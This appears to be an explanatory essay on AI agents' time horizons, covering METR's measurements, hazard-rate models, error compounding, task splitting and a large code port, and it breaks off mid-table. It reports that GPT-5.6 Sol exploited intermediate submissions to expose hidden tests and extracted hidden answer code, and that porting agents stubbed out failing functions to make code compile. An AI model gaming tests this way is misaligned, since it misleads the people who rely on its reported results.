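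Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This happened on multiple-choice science questions, on SWE-bench (a set of real software bugs to repair) and on questions about AI safety. One explanation could be that models think longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared runs of the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs were clearly more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

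This doesn't show that length itself is the cause. A run may be long because the model made an early mistake and kept trying to recover. When Hägele and colleagues deliberately lengthened the models' reasoning by raising their reasoning budgets, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that a larger budget leaves more room for backtracking and correcting errors, which would make recovery more important than length.

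Another of their experiments comes close to a laboratory version of Ngo's drift. They trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. Each training step followed a correct history, but in the test the network had to continue from its own earlier output. Incoherence rose with every step. Larger networks came closer to the right answer, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

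Averaging several attempts reduces the variance. With o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while the bias stayed the same. This works for exam questions, but an agent usually can't average over actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues did not study the mechanism behind their results, and the frontier models they tested all date from 2025. Their measure also differs from Ngo's sense of coherence, because it compares separate attempts at the same task rather than the early and late parts of one attempt. The delivery mistake in Vending-Bench was a consistent error, so it would count as bias even though it led to very incoherent behaviour.

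Nguyen and Fithian found that, on METR's tasks, agents got the same result in every run far more often than they would if the runs were independent. This suggests that random slips explain only part of the difficulty. Much of it seems to depend on what a particular task requires, and longer tasks could be harder simply because they require more.

### How well does human time predict difficulty?

On METR's first suite, the time a task takes humans predicted its difficulty for AI models well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compares the logarithm of that time with the models' average success rate on each task. The R², the share of the variation in success rate between tasks that human time accounts for, is 0.83 in the paper's chart and about 0.80 in its text. The models also tended to fail the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between them, so the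 tasks have something like a common scale of difficulty that human time can track.

*BRIDGE* (2026) reached a similar figure by inferring the difficulty of METR's tasks from which models solved them, then comparing that difficulty with human time. The R² was 0.81, and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time.

These figures are less impressive than they look because the tasks range from one second to 30 hours, and over such a wide range almost any sensible measure of size would separate the easy tasks from the hard ones. Human time is much less useful for comparing tasks of similar length, which METR found vary widely in difficulty for AI. This is one reason METR trusts the trend more than the horizon of any single model.

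The kind of task also changes with length. Tasks under a minute come from a separate collection of single-step questions, and METR noticed a jump in success rates between these and the longer tasks. Recognising a shell script and writing code for a graphics processor require different knowledge as well as different numbers of steps. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems, treats the resulting horizons as summaries of how success varies with difficulty, not as measurements of a mechanism. In METR's own tasks, too, the correlation between human time and AI success supports using human time as a gauge of difficulty, but it can't show that length itself makes a task hard.

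It also hides the nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where task length hardly predicts difficulty. *BRIDGE* could not have found this stretch because it assumed a straight line throughout.

The flat stretch matters because METR defines an AI's horizon as the task length at which its success rate is 50%. If the success rate stays near 50% between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, a small improvement at every task length makes the horizon much longer. In Nguyen and Fithian's model, an AI with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a 4-minute horizon, whether the task takes 15 seconds or 16 hours. Elsewhere on the scale, a similar ratio between horizons reflects a much larger difference in ability.

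So a tenfold increase in horizon does not always mean the same amount of progress. The flat stretch mainly affects GPT-4-era models, and it makes progress in that period look faster on METR's chart than it was. It affects comparisons between today's strongest models much less, because different ways of fitting the curve give nearly the same results for them.

We can't tell from the data why the relation is flat there. Perhaps much of the extra human time on a 20-minute task goes into reading instructions, looking things up and typing, which add little difficulty for an AI. If so, we would expect other flat stretches wherever people are slow for reasons that don't apply to a machine.

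### Does it matter what the person does with the month?

Steven Byrnes raised a more basic version of this problem in 2023 with his two one-month tasks, the book summary and the lidar research. The lidar example came from his own work on an unusual new kind of lidar, where he spent a month or two building up a set of concepts for thinking about the device. When someone proposed a laser with lower peak power, he could immediately list the consequences, even if nobody had asked the question before, because he could draw on what he had learned in the previous weeks.

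Byrnes doubted that a language model could learn in this way. A model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, hold what it has learned, while its *context window* holds the text it is currently reading. He believed that knowledge in the weights can do things that knowledge in the context window can't, and argued that no context window would turn GPT-2 into GPT-3. If he is right, an agent on a month-long project accumulates notes without gaining the understanding that a person would. He thought coding assistants succeeded because most programming resembles something already on the internet. He expected unusual programming tasks that require weeks of puzzling to remain beyond both current and future assistants based on language models.

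Ngo replied that his framework already covered the lidar case, since a system would have to be a 1-month AGI to do a month of original research.

He argues that book summaries improve gradually with skill, so passable ones could come early. But an expert with a month to spend would explore the book's ideas and the connections between them, much as Byrnes had done with his lidar, and that work would be much harder to beat. On this view, longer tasks are harder partly because human experts do better work when they have more time. The argument applies to t-AGI, which requires a system to beat experts, but not to METR's horizon, which requires only a passing result.

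Byrnes was right that length alone is a poor guide to difficulty. METR similarly does not count divisible work as a long task, and human time could not rank tasks sensibly without that distinction. The flat stretch, the wide variation between tasks of equal length, and METR's November 2026 finding that models do worse on tasks that depend on judgment also support Byrnes's point.

The strong correlation on METR's software tasks supports Ngo's narrower claim that tasks of the same length become possible closer together in time than one would otherwise expect. But tasks within one field probably resemble each other more than a book summary resembles lidar research, so the correlation may be weaker across fields.

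Byrnes's forecast about programming has held up less well so far. GPT-4, the best model when he wrote, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. By May 2026, METR estimated the leading model's horizon at 16 hours or more, which is still short of the weeks he had in mind. But if coding assistants could do only what closely resembled existing code, we might have expected progress to slow well before they reached tasks that take a professional two working days.

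His stronger claim, that a month of original lidar research is "forever beyond LLMs" without new algorithmic breakthroughs, is harder to judge. Since 2023, developers have used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train models to reason at length. People can disagree about whether this is the kind of breakthrough Byrnes meant or just a better language model. METR's published horizons don't resolve this, because they come mostly from software tasks that a program can score. A direct test would be to give an agent several weeks with a device unlike anything on the internet, then compare its answers to new questions with those of an engineer who had worked with the device for the same time.

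## What success rate should count, and how do failures build up?

An agent with a headline horizon of several hours at a 50% success rate may have a horizon of half an hour at 80%, and of minutes or even seconds at 99%. Anyone who wants to leave an agent's work unchecked needs to know its horizon at higher success rates, which is the hardest to measure.

### Why METR uses 50%

METR chose 50% because it is the easiest success rate to estimate robustly, as the Oxford researcher Toby Ord explains in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A pass-or-fail run is most informative when its outcome is most uncertain. If an agent passes 99% of tasks of some length, a hundred runs contain about one failure, and one or two extra failures by chance can double or triple the measured failure rate. On METR's logistic curve, estimating a 99% horizon takes about 25 times as many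 runs as estimating a 50% horizon equally precisely, even if every run uses a task of about the right length.

An agent that fails half the time can still save work if its results are quick to check. Suppose a task takes a person two hours, checking the agent's result takes ten minutes, and the person redoes whatever the agent got wrong. The person then spends an average of 70 minutes per task instead of 120. If checking takes an hour, the average is 120 minutes and the agent saves no time.

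At a 50% success rate, half the finished work is wrong if nobody checks it. The problem grows when tasks depend on each other, since ten in a row would all succeed only about once in a thousand tries. At 99% each, all ten would succeed about 90% of the time. Ord notes that useful work may require success rates of 80%, 99% or even 99.9999%.

METR gives several reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and human times harder to measure reliably. The result would also depend much more on methodological choices and broken tasks. For example, if the scoring program wrongly rejects correct answers on 2% of tasks, a flawless agent passes only 98% and has no 99% horizon.

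METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons in its first paper doubled at nearly the same rate, every 212 and 213 days. But this only lets us estimate how fast a 99% horizon might grow. To estimate its current length, we need a model of how success falls with task length.

### A half-life for AI agents

Ord proposed the simplest such model, which he borrowed from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal error in each minute of a task, however far it has got, with task length still measured in human time. This chance per unit of length is the *hazard rate*.

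With a constant hazard rate λ, the chance of getting through a task of length t is

S(t) = e^(−λt)

At the 50% horizon, h, this chance is one half, so λ = ln 2 / h. Substituting this gives

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Radioactive atoms decay according to the same formula, and h is the agent's half-life. To find the horizon for any other success rate p, we set S(t) equal to p and solve for t:

t = h · log₂(1/p)

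The table shows results for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, METR's lower bound for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Required success rate | Horizon as a fraction of h | Horizon if h = 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 0.322 | 5.2 hours |
| 90% | 0.152 | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 | 83 seconds |

Beyond 99%, each additional nine of reliability cuts the horizon to about a tenth. Ord calculated that, with horizons doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. If they double every four months, the delay is about two years.

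The model also implies that doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of getting each day's work right has only a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task, because it has to get both days right.

Ord suggested that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and that an agent fails the whole task if it fails any of them. If so, agents must be poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Under this model, an hour's work has the same chance of success whether we treat it as one task or as six ten-minute tasks.

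To test the idea, Ord drew half-life curves over METR's results for six agents. They fitted better than METR's logistic curves for some agents and worse for others. He judged the two models to fit about equally well overall and preferred the half-life model because it has one free parameter instead of two. He did not compare the fits formally, and he called the evidence "merely suggestive".

### How well does the half-life model fit?

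The 80% horizons provide a simple test, because the model predicts them from the 50% horizons alone. These are METR's estimates on TH1, its first task suite:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life model | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 52 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

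The prediction is close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but more than three times too long for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was also much longer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, which METR estimated at 2 hours 42 minutes, but its 80% horizon was slightly shorter. So the two horizons don't always rise together from one model to the next, even if their long-run trends are similar.

Part of the mismatch comes from how METR estimates the 80% horizon. METR reads both the 50% and 80% horizons off a single logistic curve, on which the failure rate for very easy tasks is almost zero. Agents do occasionally fail these tasks. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, explains that the curve flattens to fit these failures, which shortens the 80% horizon and lengthens the 50% horizon.

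METR's note shows this with Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was about 12 hours. When the analyst changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the agent's record was now strictly better. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours for an agent with a 50% horizon of 9 hours, so removing the easy failures removes most of the mismatch. But those failures were real, and they matter to anyone who wants reliable work.

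Human results don't fit the half-life model either. METR's human testers succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and over 20% of the 12-hour tasks. Under the model, testers with a half-life of 1.5 hours would succeed on only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. Ord understated the mismatch by giving 6.25%, because he halved the success rate for each doubling of length, whereas his model squares it. He thought that people might be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the human results combine people of different abilities, which alone could make success fall more slowly with length.

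### Hard tasks or random slips?

Differences between tasks have a similar effect. They are large for GPT-5, which always solved about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon and always failed another third. A second attempt might succeed on a task in the remaining third, but it wouldn't help with the tasks GPT-5 always failed.

This matters for Ord's model because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can hide a constant hazard rate. Here is an invented example. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of its tasks and 8 hours on the other half:

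| Human time for the task | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average success | Half-life model with h = 1.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 63% | 97% | 80% | 86% |
| 1.5 hours | 13% | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 hours | 2% | 77% | 39% | 25% |
| 8 hours | almost 0% | 50% | 25% | 2% |

The hazard is constant within every task, but the average success rate does not follow a half-life curve. It falls below the curve at first, because agents fail the hard tasks early, and is above it later, because only the easy tasks are left. The 80% horizon is 20 minutes instead of the 29 minutes that a single half-life would predict. Someone who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

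Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. It also changes what the 50% horizon means for a user. If an agent reliably does half of all two-hour tasks, a user could leave those tasks to it, but only if they can tell which ones they are. Otherwise, the user is no better off than if the agent had a 50% chance of succeeding at each task.

### Does the hazard rate fall or rise?

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his hypothesis of a constant hazard. A new analysis of METR's data had used the Weibull curve, which adds a second parameter, k:

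S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k = 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, and when k is above 1, it rises. The estimated k was below 1 for every agent and about 0.6 for most, compared with 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower hazard rates throughout, but their k was nearly the same.

With k = 0.6, an agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would have an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours instead of 5.2, and a 99% horizon of about 50 seconds instead of 14 minutes. The prediction for Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon falls from 93 minutes to 44, which is closer to METR's 27. Ord had expected this model to have a more human-like k, because its 80% horizon was so short relative to its 50% horizon. But its estimated k was similar to other agents'. He was puzzled, and suggested there might be too little data on any one model.

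The Weibull curve fits METR's data about as well as METR's logistic curve, but the two give very different predictions for very short and very long tasks. Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve's, and concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

The estimated 99% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 depends heavily on the choice of curve. Extending METR's logistic curve from the 50% and 80% horizons gives about seven seconds, while the half-life model gives about four minutes. METR's note also includes a curve capped at 99.5% success, because research on human reliability suggests that people fail even trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. An agent has no 99.9% horizon on that curve.

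The hazard rate within a task can't be inferred from any of these curves alone. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, some mixture of constant-hazard tasks would produce exactly METR's logistic curve. Other mixtures of tasks with falling or rising hazards would produce the same curve. So k < 1 in a Weibull fit may only reflect that some tasks are harder than others, and doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they go on.

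Zhao's solution is to compare repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant, two one-hour runs involve as much risk as one two-hour run, so the chance that both one-hour runs succeed should equal the chance of success on a two-hour task. This holds for easy and hard tasks alike, so it also holds for any mixture of them.

If the hazard falls as a task goes on, failure is most likely in the first hour, so two one-hour tasks are riskier than one two-hour task. If the hazard rises, the two one-hour tasks are safer. Zhao can compare the two rates to estimate whether the hazard rises or falls, without knowing how the tasks differ.

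In METR's data, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model, and the results for the five frontier models in TH1 pointed to a rising one. Zhao also cites an analysis of the task length at which four runs in a row have a 50% chance of succeeding. If the hazard were constant, the normal 50% horizon would be four times this length. It was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long, which also suggests a rising hazard.

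This doesn't show that agents wear out during a task. Runs launched together may fail together because of a shared technical fault, which makes the hazard appear to rise, so Zhao compared runs from different batches. Even so, the results on TH1.1 depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a longer version of a one-hour task. We can't test this with METR's data because METR never gives an agent the same task at two lengths.

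The tasks that GPT-5 always solves or always fails make the results especially hard to interpret. If every task were like this, two runs would both succeed as often as a single run, and Zhao's method would indicate a very steeply rising hazard. But nothing would have built up during the task, because its outcome was settled at the start. Zhao accepts that human time may just be a loose measure of difficulty, and says that answering the question requires experiments that lengthen the same task.

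### Small errors over many steps

The experiments on execution that *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes are of this kind. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured length in steps instead of human minutes. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, the number of steps it can take with a success rate of s is

H = ln s / ln p

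For a 50% success rate:

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | about 6,900 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny improvement on a test of single steps, but it lets an agent run ten times longer before it fails. To double the length of its run, an agent has to halve its error rate. Sinha and colleagues argue that progress can therefore seem to slow on short tests while the length of the tasks a model can do keeps growing exponentially.

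The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Recovery can matter as much as accuracy. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps end in a fatal error. The run it can complete half the time then grows from 69 steps to 693, without any improvement in its first attempts.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays the same by giving models a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total.

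All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting all of the first 15 turns right. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would give roughly that result, but Qwen3-32B started well above 95%. Accuracy fell as the task went on, so the hazard rate rose.

Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors in the history, the worse the models did on the hundredth turn. Models with over 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect when the history was correct, despite its length, but still got worse when it contained mistakes. Because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, the decline can't be due to some models being weaker or some questions harder.

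The Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering withstood even a history in which every answer was wrong, apparently because they worked out each new turn without relying on earlier ones. Removing the old answers from the history also helped models that did not reason. But an agent on a real project can't always ignore its history, because later work depends on what it did earlier.

Sinha and colleagues also tested how many words reasoning models could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If accuracy per step is constant, GPT-5 makes roughly one mistake in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in 2,000. But adding numbers is far simpler than most work. Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for success on long real-world tasks. Their measure also gives no credit for correcting mistakes.

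Agents with a choice of actions show a similar pattern. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites runs of Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools. After an agent departed from the usual sequence of actions, its next action was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it again, controlling for the model and the task. The paper also reports that a GPT-4 coding agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of that drop is probably because difficult edits are more likely to fail both the first time and the second.

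*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents for business decisions, also found that the hazard rises as a run goes on. It advises companies to plan for shorter runs than a constant error rate would suggest. Its projections are harder to interpret, because it gives a mean reliability of 61% per step and projects 42% success on eight-step tasks, but a single agent with 61% reliability at every step would complete all eight only about 2% of the time. The average probably covers agents or tasks that differ widely, as in the mixture example.

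These studies support a rising hazard more directly than METR's data, because they follow individual runs. But they measure hazard per step, and agents don't take a fixed number of steps for each minute a task takes a human. Better error recovery could also cancel out the rise, and voting or outside checks can catch some errors.

### What counts as a success?

All these calculations assume that we can tell a success from a failure. METR found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program. Cheating makes successes and failures even harder to tell apart.

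In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, on TH1.1. METR (2026) reports that it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In some runs, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would score its work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

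| How METR scores cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. With horizons doubling every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

Each way of scoring cheating has a drawback. Counting it as failure estimates how often the model does the work as instructed, but may underestimate what the model could do if it had no way to cheat. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding a flaw in the test, a real skill but not the one the task measures. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data on several of the long tasks that METR most needed, and the resulting interval extends up to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time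 work.

METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the 11.3-hour figure partly reflects how METR wrote its prompts.

A 50% success rate is tolerable when an automatic test can easily catch the failures, but an agent that exploits the test can make a failure look like a success. This can be worse for the user than an ordinary failure, because they then have to inspect the work itself, which takes longer.

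METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities. Based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, it judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

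## Can a long task be done as a chain of short ones?

An agent that would almost certainly fail at a month-long task might still finish it if someone divided it into hour-long tasks. If every long task split cleanly into short ones, a reliable 1-hour AGI in a good scaffold would already be a 1-year AGI, and the levels between them would mean very little.

"Reliable" is a demanding condition because errors compound. A working year is about 2,000 hours. If one failed hour ruins the project, the system has to get about 99.97% of its hours right to have an even chance of finishing. So a scheme for splitting up the work also needs a way to catch errors.

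In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo relied on splitting tasks into shorter ones only at the top of his scale, for projects that take longer than a year, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem. He held that these projects almost always break down into subtasks that don't require the full context, though having it often helps people. His post doesn't explain why a three-year project would split into one-year pieces but a one-year project wouldn't split into months, or a month into days.

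There may be a limit to how short the pieces of a long task can be, because handing work over takes time. Suppose a new worker needs a day to find out where a project stands. The project loses about a twentieth of its time if each worker stays for a month, and all of it if each stays for a day. On this view, every project has a shortest useful piece, and its length depends on how much a worker has to know before starting.

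One of Ngo's readers raised learning a profession as an objection, and it is an extreme case of a task that is hard to split into short ones. If a hundred people each learn a hundredth of surgery, none of them is a surgeon. An AI could pass its notes to the next copy of itself, but this only helps if reading notes can replace having learned the skill, which Byrnes doubted.

### What METR counts as one task

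METR avoids part of this problem through its choice of tasks. METR explains on its time-horizon page that each task should be a single job that nobody can "trivially" divide into separate parts. A thousand one-hour maths problems therefore don't count as a long task, but debugging a system does if each repair reveals the next fault.

The rule excludes work that many people could do at the same time, but not work that one person could pass to another. Ten programmers could still debug the system in turn, each leaving notes for the next, so a task that is long by METR's standard can be a chain of short ones.

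The word "trivially" is also vague. Many large projects can be split only after someone has spent days planning how to divide them, and METR's rule doesn't settle how long such projects are.

### Splitting work among people

Ought, a research non-profit, tested both kinds of splitting on human volunteers between 2018 and 2020. It used the term *factored cognition* for dividing a hard question into small pieces that people can work on without knowing the larger question. Ought hoped that AI systems could eventually work on the pieces instead.

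*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment in which 103 programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of maths problems that call for a computer program. Each programmer had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then passed them to someone who had not seen the earlier work. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The programmers started 40 problems, spent a total of 48 hours on them, and solved four.

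Handing over the work used up much of the time. One player sometimes found a ten-page document with no clear next step, and in a few cases needed the whole ten minutes to read the problem and the earlier attempts. The same player made the most progress when the notes described a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one problem, and a one-line bug survived to the end because ten minutes was too short to find it in a large, unfamiliar program.

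This is weak evidence against relays. The players spent an average of 72 minutes on each problem, which might not have been enough for one person either. Goldhaber and Evans also point out that most players were new to the format and might have improved with practice.

Ought's other experiment, Mosaic, arranged the work as a tree. People split a question into subquestions, and each person saw only one piece. According to Ought's *Progress Update* (2018), groups of seven to ten people held seven one-hour sessions, mostly on reading questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test. Most sessions limited each turn to 90 seconds. The groups finished only a few questions, because questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes needed at least one to two hours, about twelve times as long. Ought was confident that its participants could learn to solve these questions reliably, but thought the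 experiments had probably not yet reached the hard core of the problem.

In 2019 Ought switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the checking of answers. *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons, including that any interesting task needed an extremely large tree of subtasks, and that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. In the new experiments, a judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a music review, but could read at most 650 characters, too few to cover the whole review. Two experts had read all of it, one honest and one trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask them up to six questions. For each question, another judge decided in the same way which expert's reply to trust.

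These trees also grew too large. One ran for more than two months without producing an answer, although 22 people had worked through 195 assignments. Participants made avoidable mistakes too, so Ought planned to give the same piece of work to several people and let them vote.

In the last, simpler experiments, participants checked written arguments step by step. Ought (2020) found that this separated true claims from false ones better than a baseline without splitting, which did no better than chance. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* calls the method "brittle" even for arguments of one to five steps. Ought then moved on to forecasting and to Elicit, an AI research assistant, without settling whether factored cognition works.

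Some of Ought's difficulties were specific to people. A language model can read ten pages in seconds, and a developer can run the same model on the same piece a hundred times, so both the handover and the voting take much less time and effort.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took splitting and voting to an extreme with a system called MAKER. They tested it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D discs takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 discs take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six discs, after which their success rate fell to zero.

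MAKER uses a separate language model call for each move. The call receives the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the discs and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which MAKER passes to the next call. No call receives the rest of the history, so the input does not grow as the puzzle goes on.

MAKER then puts every move to a vote. It samples answers from the model until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose the model gets a move right with probability p, and all its wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

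p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The system has to win the vote on all s moves, so its chance of finishing without an error is

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]^(−s)

Here is what the formula gives for the 20-disc puzzle:

| Model's error rate per move | k = 1 (no real vote) | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 34% | 99% |
| 0.1% | almost 0% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a model with a 1% error rate, raising k by one is enough to offset making the task 99 times as long. But each piece must be tiny. If each call had to produce a hundred moves, two answers would count as the same vote only if all hundred moves matched. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

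MAKER also discards any answer that runs past 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and samples another instead of trying to repair it. In the experiment, answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten, compared with roughly one in a thousand for shorter ones. Discarding answers also reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Such repeated errors matter more than the average error rate, because voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason.

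MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. It accepted each move once that move had a lead of three votes, and the whole task took more than three million calls to the model.

The Tower of Hanoi is close to the easiest possible case for this method. Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt because they wanted to test whether models could carry out a plan, not whether they could think of one. Everything a worker needs to know fits into a short description of the pegs. With the strategy fixed, each position has one right next move, so MAKER can count votes by matching identical answers.

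Just before the largest disc moves, the other 19 must all be on the spare peg, so two teams could work on the two halves of the puzzle at the same time. By METR's rule, the million moves are more like the thousand maths problems than like debugging.

Meyerson and colleagues concede that a short program could solve the puzzle, and that there may be important problems nobody can split this finely. They also tried letting agents do the splitting themselves and got promising early results on multiplying large numbers, though multiplication, like the puzzle, has a known procedure.

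### Porting half a million lines of code

A software project from May 2026 was much messier. Bun is a popular set of tools for running JavaScript programs, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from Zig to Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner reports that up to 64 copies of Claude working at once ported the original 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, and that the port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and Sumner works there, so these figures come from an interested party.

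Three engineer-years is about 6,000 hours of work. The highest time horizon METR had published by then was "at least 16 hours". The port didn't need a horizon of 6,000 hours because Sumner could divide most of the work:

| Stage | One piece of work | How errors came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the code | One of 1,448 files | Two other agents reviewed each translation |
| Make it compile | The errors in one package, out of about 16,000 in all | The Rust compiler, then two reviewers |
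| Make it work | One failing command or test file | Bun's test suite, then two reviewers |

The reviewing agents saw the changes without the reasoning behind them, and Sumner had told them to look for reasons the code was wrong. The test suite, which makes over a million checks, was written in TypeScript, so it worked on the Rust version without changes. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and Sumner merged the new code only after every test had passed on all six platforms.

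Sumner did much of the planning, though he didn't write the Rust code by hand. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. He had agents work out when the program could safely release each piece of memory, then tried the process on three files before running it on the rest. For most of the 11 days he watched the output. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code.

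Agents sharing a copy of the code ran commands that interfered with each other's work, so Sumner banned those commands. When he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. A few hours later these problems had stopped.

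The port introduced 19 known regressions, which Bun's developers have since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Rust removes certain debugging checks from the released version of a program, and one of those checks contained an operation that Bun needed, so the fault appeared only in the release. Tests make splitting a long task much safer, but only for the behaviour they cover.

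Outside evidence confirms that the new code is in use. Willison (2026) searched the installed Claude Code program and found the names of 563 Rust source files, including Bun's. But nobody can check Sumner's estimate of how long the port would have taken people without doing it again by hand.

### Does a better scaffold lengthen the horizon?

If splitting were a general solution, models should have much longer time horizons with scaffolds that split work than with simple ones. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's usual scaffolds with two that developers had built for their own models.

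ReAct, one of METR's scaffolds, is a plain loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, METR's other scaffold, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several copies propose actions and several more rate them. OpenAI's Codex is a loop like ReAct with better tools for editing files. Claude Code can also start subagents to search code or plan the next steps. Codex and Claude Code both prompt the model to keep to-do lists on long tasks.

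Neither developer's scaffold was clearly better. METR resampled its data many times and compared the horizons in each sample:

| Model | Scaffolds compared | Share of samples in which the developer's scaffold had the longer horizon |
|---|---|---|
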